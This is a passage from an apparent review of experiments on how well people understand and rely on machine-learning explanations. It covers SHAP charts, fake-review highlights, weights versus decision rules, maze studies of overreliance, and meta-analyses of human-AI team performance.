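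Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran the opposite experiment, in which the form stayed the same and the content changed. They showed 796 people pairs of bar charts in a single style. Each pair explained two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings, and people chose the one that would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. Since the researchers tested both on New York, the New York model was the right choice. The charts came from SHAP, from the weights of two kinds of linear regression (ridge and lasso), or from random numbers. People chose correctly this often on two versions of the data, one of which included extra features:

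| Content of the charts | Basic features | With extra features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |

Content therefore seems to matter even when every chart looks alike. The 69.5% for SHAP is less impressive, though, given that random charts scored 60.2% on the same data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random charts chose the model with the smaller displayed error, which was correct for six of the ten pairs. The comparison between methods also does not isolate the effect of content, because the ridge and lasso charts showed those models' own weights, while the SHAP charts explained a different model.

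The experiment also varied the number of bars from 1 to 19, which made no detectable difference. Long charts may still take more effort to read than short ones, but the benefit of the information in the extra bars may have offset that effort.

The listing in a question affected people's answers more than nearly anything else the researchers varied. So if two groups see different cases, a difference between their scores may come from the cases and not the explanations. The researchers found the listing's effect with a statistical model that separates each person's ability from each question's difficulty. A later section covers a study of interactive explanations that uses the Rasch model to do the same.

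### The same content in different forms

To isolate the effect of form, an experimenter has to present the same content in several ways, such as the sentence, the list and the tree that all described the three-of-five loan rule. These versions are equally faithful, so any difference in results between them comes from the form alone.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, come close to this design. They gave people problems to solve with binary trees, propositional rules, oblique rules and decision tables, which typically have a column for each combination of conditions. People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and voted them the easiest to use. Oblique rules are harder to match with the other formats for content. Propositional rules test one feature at a time,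 as tables and trees usually do, but oblique rules test a weighted sum, such as "reject if three times the missed payments plus the number of loans exceeds ten". Rewriting an oblique rule exactly as a table or tree can take many more entries, and with continuous features it may be impossible.

Tables are not always the best format. An older laboratory experiment, *Structured tools and conditional logic*, compared them with trees and with structured English, a restricted style of writing for instructions. Participants did two tasks that resembled steps in programming. In the first, identifying the conditions that lead to each action, trees were best and tables were worst. One possible reason this conflicts with the findings of Huysmans and colleagues is that a table makes it easy to look up the outcome for one case but harder to find all the conditions for an outcome, which are spread across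 several columns. If so, the extrinsic difficulty of a format depends on the task people use it for.

The more recent *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between formats. It studied Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good machine settings by trying some and modelling the results. The 213 participants adjusted a virtual egg cooker with six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. A computer had recommended slightly wrong values, and people had five attempts to correct them and produce a soft-boiled egg. They cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three different eggs with an explanation added. Each person saw explanations in only one format, which was a bar chart, a rule or a short text.

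People succeeded with 185 of 639 eggs without explanations (29%) and 344 of 639 with them (54%). The explanation formats did not differ significantly in success (p = 0.47) or in the number of attempts needed (p = 0.89). The formats also did not differ in how well people felt they understood the cooker or how demanding they found the task.

The benefit of having an explanation is less certain than it appears from these figures, because people always cooked the eggs without explanations before the eggs with them. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to discourage people from reusing earlier solutions, but they had no group cook all six without explanations, which would have shown how much practice alone helps. Practice does not affect the comparison between formats, since each group saw its explanations at the same stage. Judging by the spread of individual success rates, that comparison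 has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The content of the explanations probably helped people more than the format did. The explanations showed which settings to leave alone, and the rule and the text also gave narrow ranges for the others. For an ostrich egg, the text advised a starting temperature between 32 and 34 degrees, when the control allowed anything from 0 to 35. Finding those two numbers solves much of the problem, and they are easy to find in any short explanation. The chart did not match the other formats exactly, because the lengths of its bars also showed how much a change was likely to worsen the result. Chakraborty and colleagues write that real industrial systems often have more than 25 settings. The format might matter more with that many than it did with six, because people would have to search a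 long paragraph for each range, while a chart or table could line up the ranges with the controls.

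## Experiments that vary the model and the explanation together

In a crossed design, researchers test every explanation method on every model. They can then check whether a method suits one model better than another, which they can't do by varying only the model, and whether the best method for one model is also the best for a different one, which they can't do by varying only the explanation.

Suppose the bank repeats its comparison of the bar chart and the table with a second model, which only adds up its inputs. Its loan officers need these times to understand each model:

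| | Bar chart | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 25 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Additive model | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |

If the bank had tested only the current model, it would have chosen tables for everything, and officers would have spent four unnecessary minutes on the additive model. If it had tested both models with charts alone, the additive model would have seemed 17 minutes easier. With the better format for each model the difference is 6 minutes, which is a better estimate of how far the two differ in intrinsic difficulty. Statisticians speak of an interaction when the advantage of one method over another depends on the model. (Later sections explain how to analyse interactions and describe an experiment on mazes with easy and hard explanations.)

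In the studies by González and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues, attribution methods ranked differently on different models, which suggests an interaction between model and explanation. But each study compared similar-looking explanations of similar kinds of model. Three other experiments used more varied models or explanations.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, studied whether a simple or a complex model better helps people spot fake hotel reviews. They used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and half written by paid workers about imagined stays. The simple model was a linear classifier (a support vector machine) that adds up a fixed weight for each word. It classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly. The complex model was BERT, a neural network that processes each word in the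 context of the words around it. It classified 90.9% correctly.

Each explanation highlighted the ten most important words in a review. For the linear classifier, the researchers used the model's weights to choose the words, and coloured a word green if it pointed to a genuine review and red if it pointed to a fake one. For BERT, they used either LIME, with the same two colours, or attention. Attention values can't be negative, so those highlights were all blue and showed only how important each word was.

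The 480 participants formed six groups of 80. Three of the groups first trained on ten reviews, judging each one before they saw the correct answer, the model's prediction and the highlights. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews with highlights but without the model's predictions. The paper shows the results as a chart, and the slides for *Why is Chicago deceptive?* give the percentages of correct answers:

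| Highlights | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier's weights | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT, LIME | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT, attention | 54.1% | 58.2% |

People did best with the less accurate model. The three kinds of highlight differed significantly from one another, and training helped significantly.

The lack of colours probably accounts for much of attention's poor result. In a separate experiment, Lai and colleagues trained another 480 people on the linear classifier and varied the help they received afterwards. People who saw the classifier's highlights in red and green were right 70.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for those who saw them all in blue, which was no better than the 60.4% for people who saw no highlights. The model was the same, so the loss of about 13 points comes from extrinsic difficulty.

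Together, the two experiments cover part of a crossed design of model and explanation. Among trained people, highlights in one colour gave almost the same accuracy with the linear classifier (57.8%) as with BERT (58.2%). With two colours, accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher with the linear classifier than with BERT. The simple model's advantage therefore seems to depend on the form of explanation. This is only suggestive, because training differed somewhat between the experiments, and attention may select worse words than LIME, whatever their colour.

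No participants saw LIME explanations of the linear classifier, a condition that would have helped explain the remaining gap. LIME's surrogate is linear, so it should roughly recover the classifier's own weights. If people had done as well with those explanations as with the weights, the lower score for BERT with LIME would have come from BERT or from how poorly a linear surrogate fits it, not from a general weakness of LIME.

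Changing the model also changed which words people saw highlighted. Lai, Cai and Tan found that, with every explanation method they used, the important words of traditional models were more similar to one another than to those of deep models. A linear classifier also gives each word the same weight in every review, so anyone who learns that "Chicago" suggests a fake can use it throughout. People who only imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places. In a pilot study with 16 students, some memorised such words. With BERT, the same word can suggest a fake in one review and a genuine review in another. That may be why training added about 9 points with the linear classifier's highlights and only 4 to 6 with BERT's, although Lai and colleagues report no test of that difference.

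The scores also include a great deal of task difficulty, because participants had to judge the reviews rather than predict the models. If people judge 72.8% of reviews correctly and the linear classifier about 86.3%, they could agree with it on anywhere from 59% to 87% of reviews. For BERT with LIME, the range is 56% to 74%. These ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which model people could predict better. It does show that people were far from predicting BERT perfectly, since they would then have scored about 91%.

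### Editing reviews to change the prediction

BERT's disadvantage was extrinsic if a better explanation could remove it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) compared BERT (89.8% accurate) with a logistic regression that was about as accurate (87.8%). They used the same kind of reviews but tried more explanations of BERT, and they asked people to guess the models' predictions instead of the correct labels.

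For each review, participants first guessed the model's prediction. They then had up to three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident in its prediction, and could watch its confidence change as they worked. They had to preserve the experience the review described, so they could shorten "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent unfriendly staff. They did 20 training reviews, with highlights that appeared after the guess, and 10 test reviews without highlights. A test review followed every two training reviews, because Hase and Bansal's students had struggled to remember what they had learned.

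The 173 participants formed seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with the logistic regression, one without explanations and one with the model's weights shown as highlights. Of the five BERT groups, one saw no explanations, one saw LIME and one saw integrated gradients. The other two saw highlights from a linear "student" that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT's predictions on 13,700 more hotel reviews. One of these two groups also received a list of 40 cue words, made up of the 20 that pointed most strongly to each class.

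| Model and explanation | Predictions guessed correctly | Confidence lowered in training | Confidence lowered in test | Predictions reversed in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, own weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
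| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, student's weights and cue words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

(The researchers measured confidence in percentage points.)

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, which were only a little better than chance for both models. This is striking for the logistic regression, which researchers usually call interpretable. Participants had seen its exact weights and, by making about seven edits per review, had seen its output on a couple of hundred texts.

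Editing produced clearer differences. In the test, people with the cue words lowered BERT's confidence by about 14 points more than people without explanations, and the share of its predictions they reversed was about 19 points higher. Both effects are well outside the margin of error. The student's weights alone had a smaller effect, not significant at the 5% level. LIME and integrated gradients gave no detectable benefit once the highlights were gone. For the logistic regression, people with the weights lowered confidence by an extra 3 points in the test. This effect is described as significant at the 5% level in the paper's text, but the table gives only the 10% level and a range of −0.2 to 6.0 points.

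LIME seems to have failed because of the content of its explanations, not their readability. The first word people replaced was among the most strongly highlighted fifth 67% of the time in the LIME group, compared with 47% in the group with the student's weights. People in the LIME group followed the highlighting more often, but their edits to those words contributed less to lowering BERT's confidence.

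Highlighting with linear weights was the only explanation that Arora and colleagues tried on both models, and the weights came from the model itself for the logistic regression but from a student model for BERT. The benefit in the test was about 3 points for the logistic regression and 5 for BERT, so there is no evidence that it depended on the model. They never tried LIME or integrated gradients on the logistic regression. They also didn't give anyone a list of its strongest cue words, which would have been easy to produce. The missing list is the more important gap, because the list for BERT had the largest effect in the study and one might have worked equally well for the simpler model.

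Without explanations, people lowered BERT's confidence by more than the logistic regression's (9.2 points versus 5.9) and guessed its predictions correctly slightly more often. BERT, the more complex model, was apparently no harder to learn by trial and error. But two equally accurate models can differ in how much their confidence shifts when a word is changed, so lowering confidence by one point may be easier with one model than with the other.

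### Did the surrogate make BERT easier, or replace it?

Arora and colleagues gave every BERT group the same goal and measured how far BERT's own confidence fell. If the student's cue words had been irrelevant to BERT, using them would not have lowered its confidence. This partly answers the objection that people learned about the student, an easy linear surrogate, instead of BERT. For this goal, the student explained BERT better than LIME or integrated gradients did, and it lowered extrinsic difficulty.

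The objection is stronger at higher accuracy. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the additional reviews, so a person who had mastered the student completely would still have mispredicted BERT on about one in eight. To do better, she would have to learn how BERT uses context, which the student doesn't capture at all. Settling for 88% means accepting an easier target. The agreement figure may also overstate how closely the student matches BERT. The additional reviews came from TripAdvisor, like the genuine ones in the original data. If BERT called most of them genuine, a student that always answered "genuine" would have agreed with it most of the time.

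With the student's weights and cue words, people correctly guessed 55.7% of BERT's predictions, far below the student's limit. The student is linear but has a weight for every word in its vocabulary, so predicting its output requires some idea of how dozens of words in a review add up. Editing requires much less, because a participant who remembers a few effective words can insert or delete them and see the effect. About one edit in five used a cue word, even in the test, when people had to remember the list.

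The surrogate therefore made BERT easier to manipulate but no easier to predict. The manipulation result would matter to someone protecting a fake-review detector, and the prediction result would matter to a hotel owner who wants to know whether the detector will flag her guests' reviews.

Results on fake reviews may not apply to other texts. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) points out that genuine and fake reviews often share the same vocabulary and express similar sentiments. Highlighting single words works better for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, where certain words clearly belong to one class.

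### Weights and rules for wine and mushrooms

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, came closer to a fully crossed design. They trained one small neural network to classify wines as high or low quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six attributes. They explained both networks with two kinds of surrogate: logistic regression weights, which people could multiply by the attributes and add up, and a decision tree, or "rules". A third, hybrid condition switched at random between the two.

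The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that participants could not rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. Each of the 340 participants worked on one problem with one kind of explanation. They first predicted the network's output for 40 cases and saw the right answer after each. In another 40 cases, they tried to reverse the network's prediction by changing one attribute as little as possible. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others. (The paper counts 27,600 trials in total, although 340 people with 80 trials each make 27,200.)

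Weights and rules differed clearly in three comparisons:

| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, predicting with the explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Wine, predicting with the explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Wine, reversing the prediction | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the data. Wine quality depends fairly linearly on a wine's attributes, which suits weights, while the mushroom data are less linear, which suits a tree. The best method does seem to depend on the model being explained, but the reversal is not clear-cut. On wine, weights had no clear advantage in prediction while people could see the explanation. The statistical model that the researchers describe also has no interaction between the explanation and the problem, so the evidence consists of separate comparisons within each problem.

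Hiding the rules reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine, whereas hiding the weights made no significant difference. A designer therefore has more reason to choose rules for a screen that the user can always consult than for a training course.

Participants had seen the explanation in other trials, so the trials that hid it are not a control condition. Everyone also received feedback on 40 predictions. The study can compare weights with rules, but it can't show how much either helped beyond learning from examples alone.

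People succeeded much less often at reversing predictions than at making them. The researchers conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder, which is plausible because people have to reason backwards from the result. But the percentages exaggerate the difference, because someone who guesses predictions is right half the time, while randomly changing one of six attributes may succeed less often. People also got no feedback in the counterfactual task.

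### How people choose a strategy

Designers could make better use of the interaction if they knew what caused it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while using the explanations, and identified seven strategies. Some students who were shown weights did rough arithmetic. Others ignored the exact numbers and remembered only, for example, that a high alcohol content pushed the prediction strongly towards Type 2. Students who were shown rules followed the tree from the top. To reverse a prediction, people might work backwards through the sum, move an attribute's value across one of the tree's cut-offs, or repeat a change they had made earlier.

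The researchers then built CoXAM, a computer model of a person who uses these strategies. CoXAM stores each weight, cut-off and branch as a separate item in memory. The strength of an item is

ln(sum of 1/√t over all past uses) − mismatches with what the person is looking for + random noise

where t is the time since each use. An item that the person used 4 and 25 seconds ago has a sum of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the person uses it again now, the sum one second later is about 1.6. CoXAM can recall an item only if its strength exceeds a threshold.

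This helps to explain why rules are harder to remember. To follow a three-level tree from memory, a person must recall about ten items in the right order: an attribute, a cut-off and a branch at each level, then the final answer. If she has a 95% chance of recalling each one, her chance of recalling them all is about 60%, and a single failure can send her down the wrong branch. If she forgets one of six weights instead, she can still add up the other five and will often get the right answer.

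CoXAM chooses between strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

value = probability of a correct answer − γ × expected time in seconds

where γ is how much a second is worth to the person. CoXAM allows one second for reading an item and two for each mental calculation, plus time to decide, which is longer when the evidence is mixed. On wine with the explanation visible, its simulated users reached 75.5% accuracy in 11.2 seconds by judging the weights intuitively, and 72.1% in 8.7 seconds by following the tree. With γ = 0.01, the values are 0.643 and 0.634, so a person who could use either would choose the weights. With γ = 0.02, they are 0.531 and 0.547, and the same person would choose the tree. In the hybrid condition, CoXAM did favour the tree on wine because it was faster, even though the weights were slightly more accurate.

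A small neural network inside CoXAM makes these choices. It has no advance information about how well each strategy will work on a new problem, so the researchers trained it on four other datasets and let it adjust with experience. It mostly used intuitive judgments of the weights on the wine dataset and rough arithmetic on the mushroom dataset. The researchers think arithmetic was harder on wine because the values were larger. Some of that difficulty would be extrinsic, since a designer could change the units without changing the model being explained.

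CoXAM reproduced people's average accuracy closely. Across the twelve combinations of problem, explanation and visibility, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 in the prediction task and was typically off by 1.8 percentage points. In the counterfactual task, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. CoXAM also fitted individual answers better than simpler alternatives, such as assuming that people follow the surrogate with occasional slips. The exception was people given rules for the mushroom problem, where that assumption fitted slightly better after a penalty for CoXAM's additional parameters.

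The close match is partly a result of fitting. The researchers adjusted three settings for each participant using the same trials that they then compared with CoXAM's output, so these figures do not show how well it would predict new people. The researchers also did not observe which strategies the 340 participants used, so the estimate that they repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the counterfactual trials with rules is CoXAM's inference from their answers. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoXAM to form hypotheses and then testing those on people.

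### Other differences between wine and mushrooms

The wine and mushroom problems differ in more than linearity. The mushroom tree had two fewer end points than the wine tree, which could make rules look better on mushrooms. The sizes of the numbers also differed, as did the accuracy of the networks (85.0% for wine and 78.2% for mushrooms). With only two problems, any of these differences could have produced the interaction.

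The surrogates also differed in how well they fitted the networks. For the prediction task, the researchers chose cases so that each surrogate agreed with its network 90% of the time. This makes the comparison of usability fairer, but it hides any difference in how well weights and rules fit ordinary cases. It also doesn't equalise the surrogates in the counterfactual task, where people create new cases by changing an attribute. For example, a tree might put its cut-off for alcohol at 11% when the network changes its answer only at 11.5%. Someone who follows the tree correctly and raises the alcohol to just above 11% will fail to change the network's answer.

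CoXAM's simulations suggest that this happened often on wine. When its simulated users moved an attribute across a visible cut-off, they reversed the tree's prediction 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. When they used weights intuitively, the figures were 56% and 50%. The simulated users were therefore at least as good at applying the rules as the weights, and the rules did worse mainly because they described the wine network badly. On mushrooms, the drop was similar for both strategies, from 69% to 49% with rules and from 71% to 45% with weights.

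To isolate the effect of linearity, researchers could keep the same wines, with the same attributes and units, and train one network on artificial labels produced by a weighted sum and another on artificial labels produced by a few cut-offs. But a small tree can reproduce a few cut-offs exactly and a weighted sum only roughly, and the reverse is true of a set of weights. Some of the interaction between model and explanation would therefore still come from differences in faithfulness, so researchers would have to measure how well each surrogate fits the model on the cases people create as well as on the test cases.

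## Studies of decisions made with AI help

A loan officer has to decide whether an applicant will repay. She rarely needs to predict what the bank's model will recommend, because the recommendation is already on her screen. An explanation is useful if it helps her tell good recommendations from bad ones. Researchers study such decisions by giving people a task, an AI's answer and sometimes an explanation, then counting how many final answers people get right.

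In decision studies, task difficulty affects every result. Someone who understands the model completely scores 100% in a forward simulation test, but may still answer wrongly in a decision study because the right answer is a fact about the world that she may not know.

A model can be easy to explain even when its task is hard. Judging whether a borrower will still be paying in ten years is very difficult, but one sentence can fully describe a model that rejects anyone with two missed payments.

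For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of the final answers depends on three numbers:

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − o)

where a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, r is the share of those right answers that the person accepts, and o is the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Researchers call o overreliance. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and the officer accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 84%. An explanation that cuts overreliance to 30% raises it to 90%. But if the explanation also makes her more suspicious of right answers, so that she accepts only 85% of them, her accuracy falls to 82%. None of these numbers measures how well she understands the model, since she may catch its mistakes simply because she knows a lot about borrowers.

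### Mazes with a simulated AI

Several earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether this depends on how much work an explanation saves. In five studies with 731 people in total, participants chose which of four possible exits the start of a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze. The researchers made it right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Someone who guessed at random would agree with a quarter of its wrong suggestions.

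Mazes let the researchers vary three things separately:

- **Task difficulty:** the maze had 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.
- **Explanation difficulty:** the AI's path appeared either as a highlighted line on the maze or as a list of directions beside it ("left, up, right, up"), with one word per step.
- **Payment:** in one study, people earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze.

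When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

The line and the list describe the same path, so any difference between their results is extrinsic. Intrinsic difficulty played little part because there was no real model to understand. The researchers spread the AI's mistakes across short, medium and long solutions so that people would not notice a pattern. A participant could make excellent decisions without being able to predict what the AI would suggest next.

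The first study compared the suggestion alone with the suggestion plus a highlighted path. The second added people who saw the written path. The third added two explanations that made mistakes more obvious. One stopped the line where it hit a wall, and the other coloured the rest of the path blue. The fourth study varied the bonus.

Vasconcelos and colleagues chart the overreliance rates and estimate the differences between conditions with a statistical model. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, since one interval extends past 150 and two rates cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points. The last column of the table shows what each estimated change would do to an overreliance rate of 50%.

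| Change | Maze size | Fall in overreliance (95% interval) | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone → highlighted path | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% |
| Suggestion alone → highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% |
| Suggestion alone → highlighted path | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
| Written path → highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 16% |
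| Written path → highlighted path | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
| Suggestion alone → path that stops at the wall | Large | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) | 3% |
| 1-cent bonus → 50-cent bonus | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |

Highlighted paths worked clearly better than written ones as explanations on both medium and large mazes. In an unplanned analysis, the written path was no better than no explanation at any maze size. Its extrinsic difficulty had apparently cancelled all the benefit of its information.

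The evidence on task difficulty is less firm. The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only on large mazes. The estimated effect grew with maze size, as the researchers had expected, but the intervals overlap heavily. By a rough calculation, the effect was 0.8 ± 1.5 greater on large mazes than on medium ones, so the increase could be due to chance. On small mazes, people had little overreliance to reduce, because the researchers had kept only small mazes that all six people in a preliminary test solved alone.

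The overreliance rate with the blue path was 0%, but only 15 people used it and each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate could be several per cent. The blue path also has limited practical relevance, because software that can detect an illegal move could itself reject the suggestion.

### The costs and benefits of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice, though not always a conscious one, whereas some psychologists attribute it to mental shortcuts that people can hardly avoid. A person can agree with the AI, do the task alone or check the explanation, and tends to do whichever brings the most benefit for the effort. They give no formula for this, but CoXAM's expresses the idea well. It is the probability of a correct answer minus γ times the expected time in seconds, where γ is the value of a second.

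The numbers below are invented for a large maze. The times for checking include solving the maze alone whenever the check reveals a mistake.

| Strategy | Chance of being right | Time | Value if γ = 0.002 | Value if γ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the AI | 80% | 2 s | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Solve the maze alone | 85% | 90 s | 0.670 | 0.805 |
| Check a written path | 95% | 80 s | 0.790 | 0.910 |
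| Check a highlighted path | 95% | 15 s | 0.920 | 0.943 |

With γ = 0.002, a person who has only the AI's suggestion does best to agree with it. A written path doesn't change this, because checking it takes nearly as long as solving the maze, but a highlighted path is worth checking. On a small maze she can solve in five seconds, she doesn't need either explanation.

A larger bonus makes accuracy worth more compared with time, which has the same effect as a lower γ. With γ = 0.0005, solving the maze alone becomes slightly better than agreeing with the AI, so overreliance should fall even without an explanation. This fits the fourth study, where 114 people each worked under both bonus levels and relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents.

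People should check an explanation when checking takes less effort than doing the task alone and improves accuracy enough to justify the extra effort over simply agreeing with the AI. Task difficulty affects the first condition, and extrinsic difficulty affects both.

### The price of an explanation

The fifth study measured how much people would give up to have an explanation. Each of the 76 participants chose five times between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits, starting at 50. If a participant took the explanation, the next offer for it was supposed to fall, and if she turned it down, the offer rose. The offers should approach the amount at which she has no preference between the two options. If that amount is 70 credits, the explanation is worth 30 credits to her.

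Highlighted paths were worth about 17 credits more to people on medium mazes than on small ones (95% interval 5 to 29). On medium mazes, they were worth about 19 credits more than written paths (10 to 28). Since 100 credits paid 10 cents on medium mazes, the second difference is just under 2 cents per maze. People valued the explanations that had reduced overreliance in the earlier studies more highly, which supports the cost-benefit account.

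The exact values are doubtful, however, because the paper's formula for adjusting the offer does not match its description. Under the formula, if someone took the explanation twice in a row, the offer would fall from 50 to 25, then rise to 37.5. Even if a person always took it, the offer would settle at about 33 credits, so no explanation could be worth more than 67. If the software used this formula, it probably understated high values, though that would not easily explain why people preferred highlighted paths to written ones.

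### Explanations that cannot settle the answer

A highlighted path is an unusual explanation because tracing it shows whether the answer is right. A bar chart of a loan decision shows what influenced the model, but nobody can use it to check whether the applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that feature attributions and highlighted image patches tell people less than their paths did, and they leave it to future work to test whether their account applies to these explanations.

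The researchers had first tried to test a similar idea in two studies, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The effects did not look large, so the researchers stopped both studies far short of the planned number of participants and did not report the figures. They suspect that five paragraphs were too easy, since many people wrote that they had just skimmed or searched the text. That is plausible, but the evidence for their account comes only from a task that they chose after another had failed.

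In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with diagnoses from an AI that was 81% accurate. Later stages added the AI's probability for each diagnosis, the suspected location of the tumour, and areas of high and low confidence within that location.

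High confidence scores increased the clinicians' trust but led to overreliance and made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores made them more cautious and slower. A confidence score takes a second to read, so its extrinsic difficulty is low, but it gives the clinician no means of checking the diagnosis. In the terms of the cost-benefit account, a high score makes agreeing look more valuable without making checking any cheaper. (Everyone went through the stages in the same order with ten images in each, so practice and tiredness may have affected comparisons between them.)

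Results from other tasks also conflict. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites several studies in which explanations made people more accurate. It also describes an income-prediction experiment in which showing similar cases helped people when the AI was right, while feature-based explanations tended to increase overreliance when the AI was wrong.

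### What the pooled studies found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. One experiment can supply several effect sizes if it has more than one condition or measure of performance.

They express each effect as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison:

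| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem, because the analysis did not require each experiment to test the same AI with and without explanations. The two rows can therefore differ in their tasks, people and models. For example, if researchers tend to add explanations when a task is hard, the difficulty could hide a benefit of the explanations. Comparing explanation methods across different models causes the same problem.

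The person's ability at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with it on photographs of birds. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are better at knowing when to trust the AI.

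The same researchers have since automated the analysis, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people with AI help did better overall than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone than those without (p = 0.002).

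That result conflicts with the earlier one, but it does not establish that explanations help people judge an AI's answers. If people score 60% alone and the AI scores 80%, people who are persuaded to accept every AI answer gain 20 points without understanding any of them. A generative model's explanation may also teach people about the task itself. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the 2026 analysis exploratory because they did not correct for the number of comparisons and the features of the experiments overlap. Their checks of the AI agents' work covered only 30 papers at each step.

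### Can an average near zero hide useful explanations?

The maze studies and the 2024 analysis are compatible if explanations make checking easier in some experiments but not in most. In the 2024 analysis, the gain over people alone was 0.03 smaller with explanations than without, with a margin of error of roughly 0.17 if we treat the two groups as independent. The average benefit of explanations could therefore be as high as about 0.14. If explanations gave a benefit of 0.4 in a third of the experiments and none in the rest, the average would be 0.13, which is just within that limit. The same benefit in two-thirds of them would give an average of 0.27, which is too high unless explanations did harm in the others.

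The results vary enough to allow for such a mixture. More than 90% of the variation between effect sizes in the 2024 analysis was beyond what chance would produce, but differences between tasks, people and AI systems could also explain it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but say they had too few studies to test this.

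To test the reconciliation, each study would need one group that sees the AI's answers with explanations and another that sees the same answers without them. Researchers would also have to record:

- how long the task takes people alone, and how often they get it right
- how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation, and how many mistakes they find when they have to check
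- how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones
- what people gain from a correct answer

If the cost-benefit account is right, explanations should reduce overreliance most in the studies where they save people the most time checking the AI's advice. A simulation test on the same model would show whether people who decide badly don't understand the model or only find the task hard. A later section covers measures from decision theory of how much an explanation could improve decisions.

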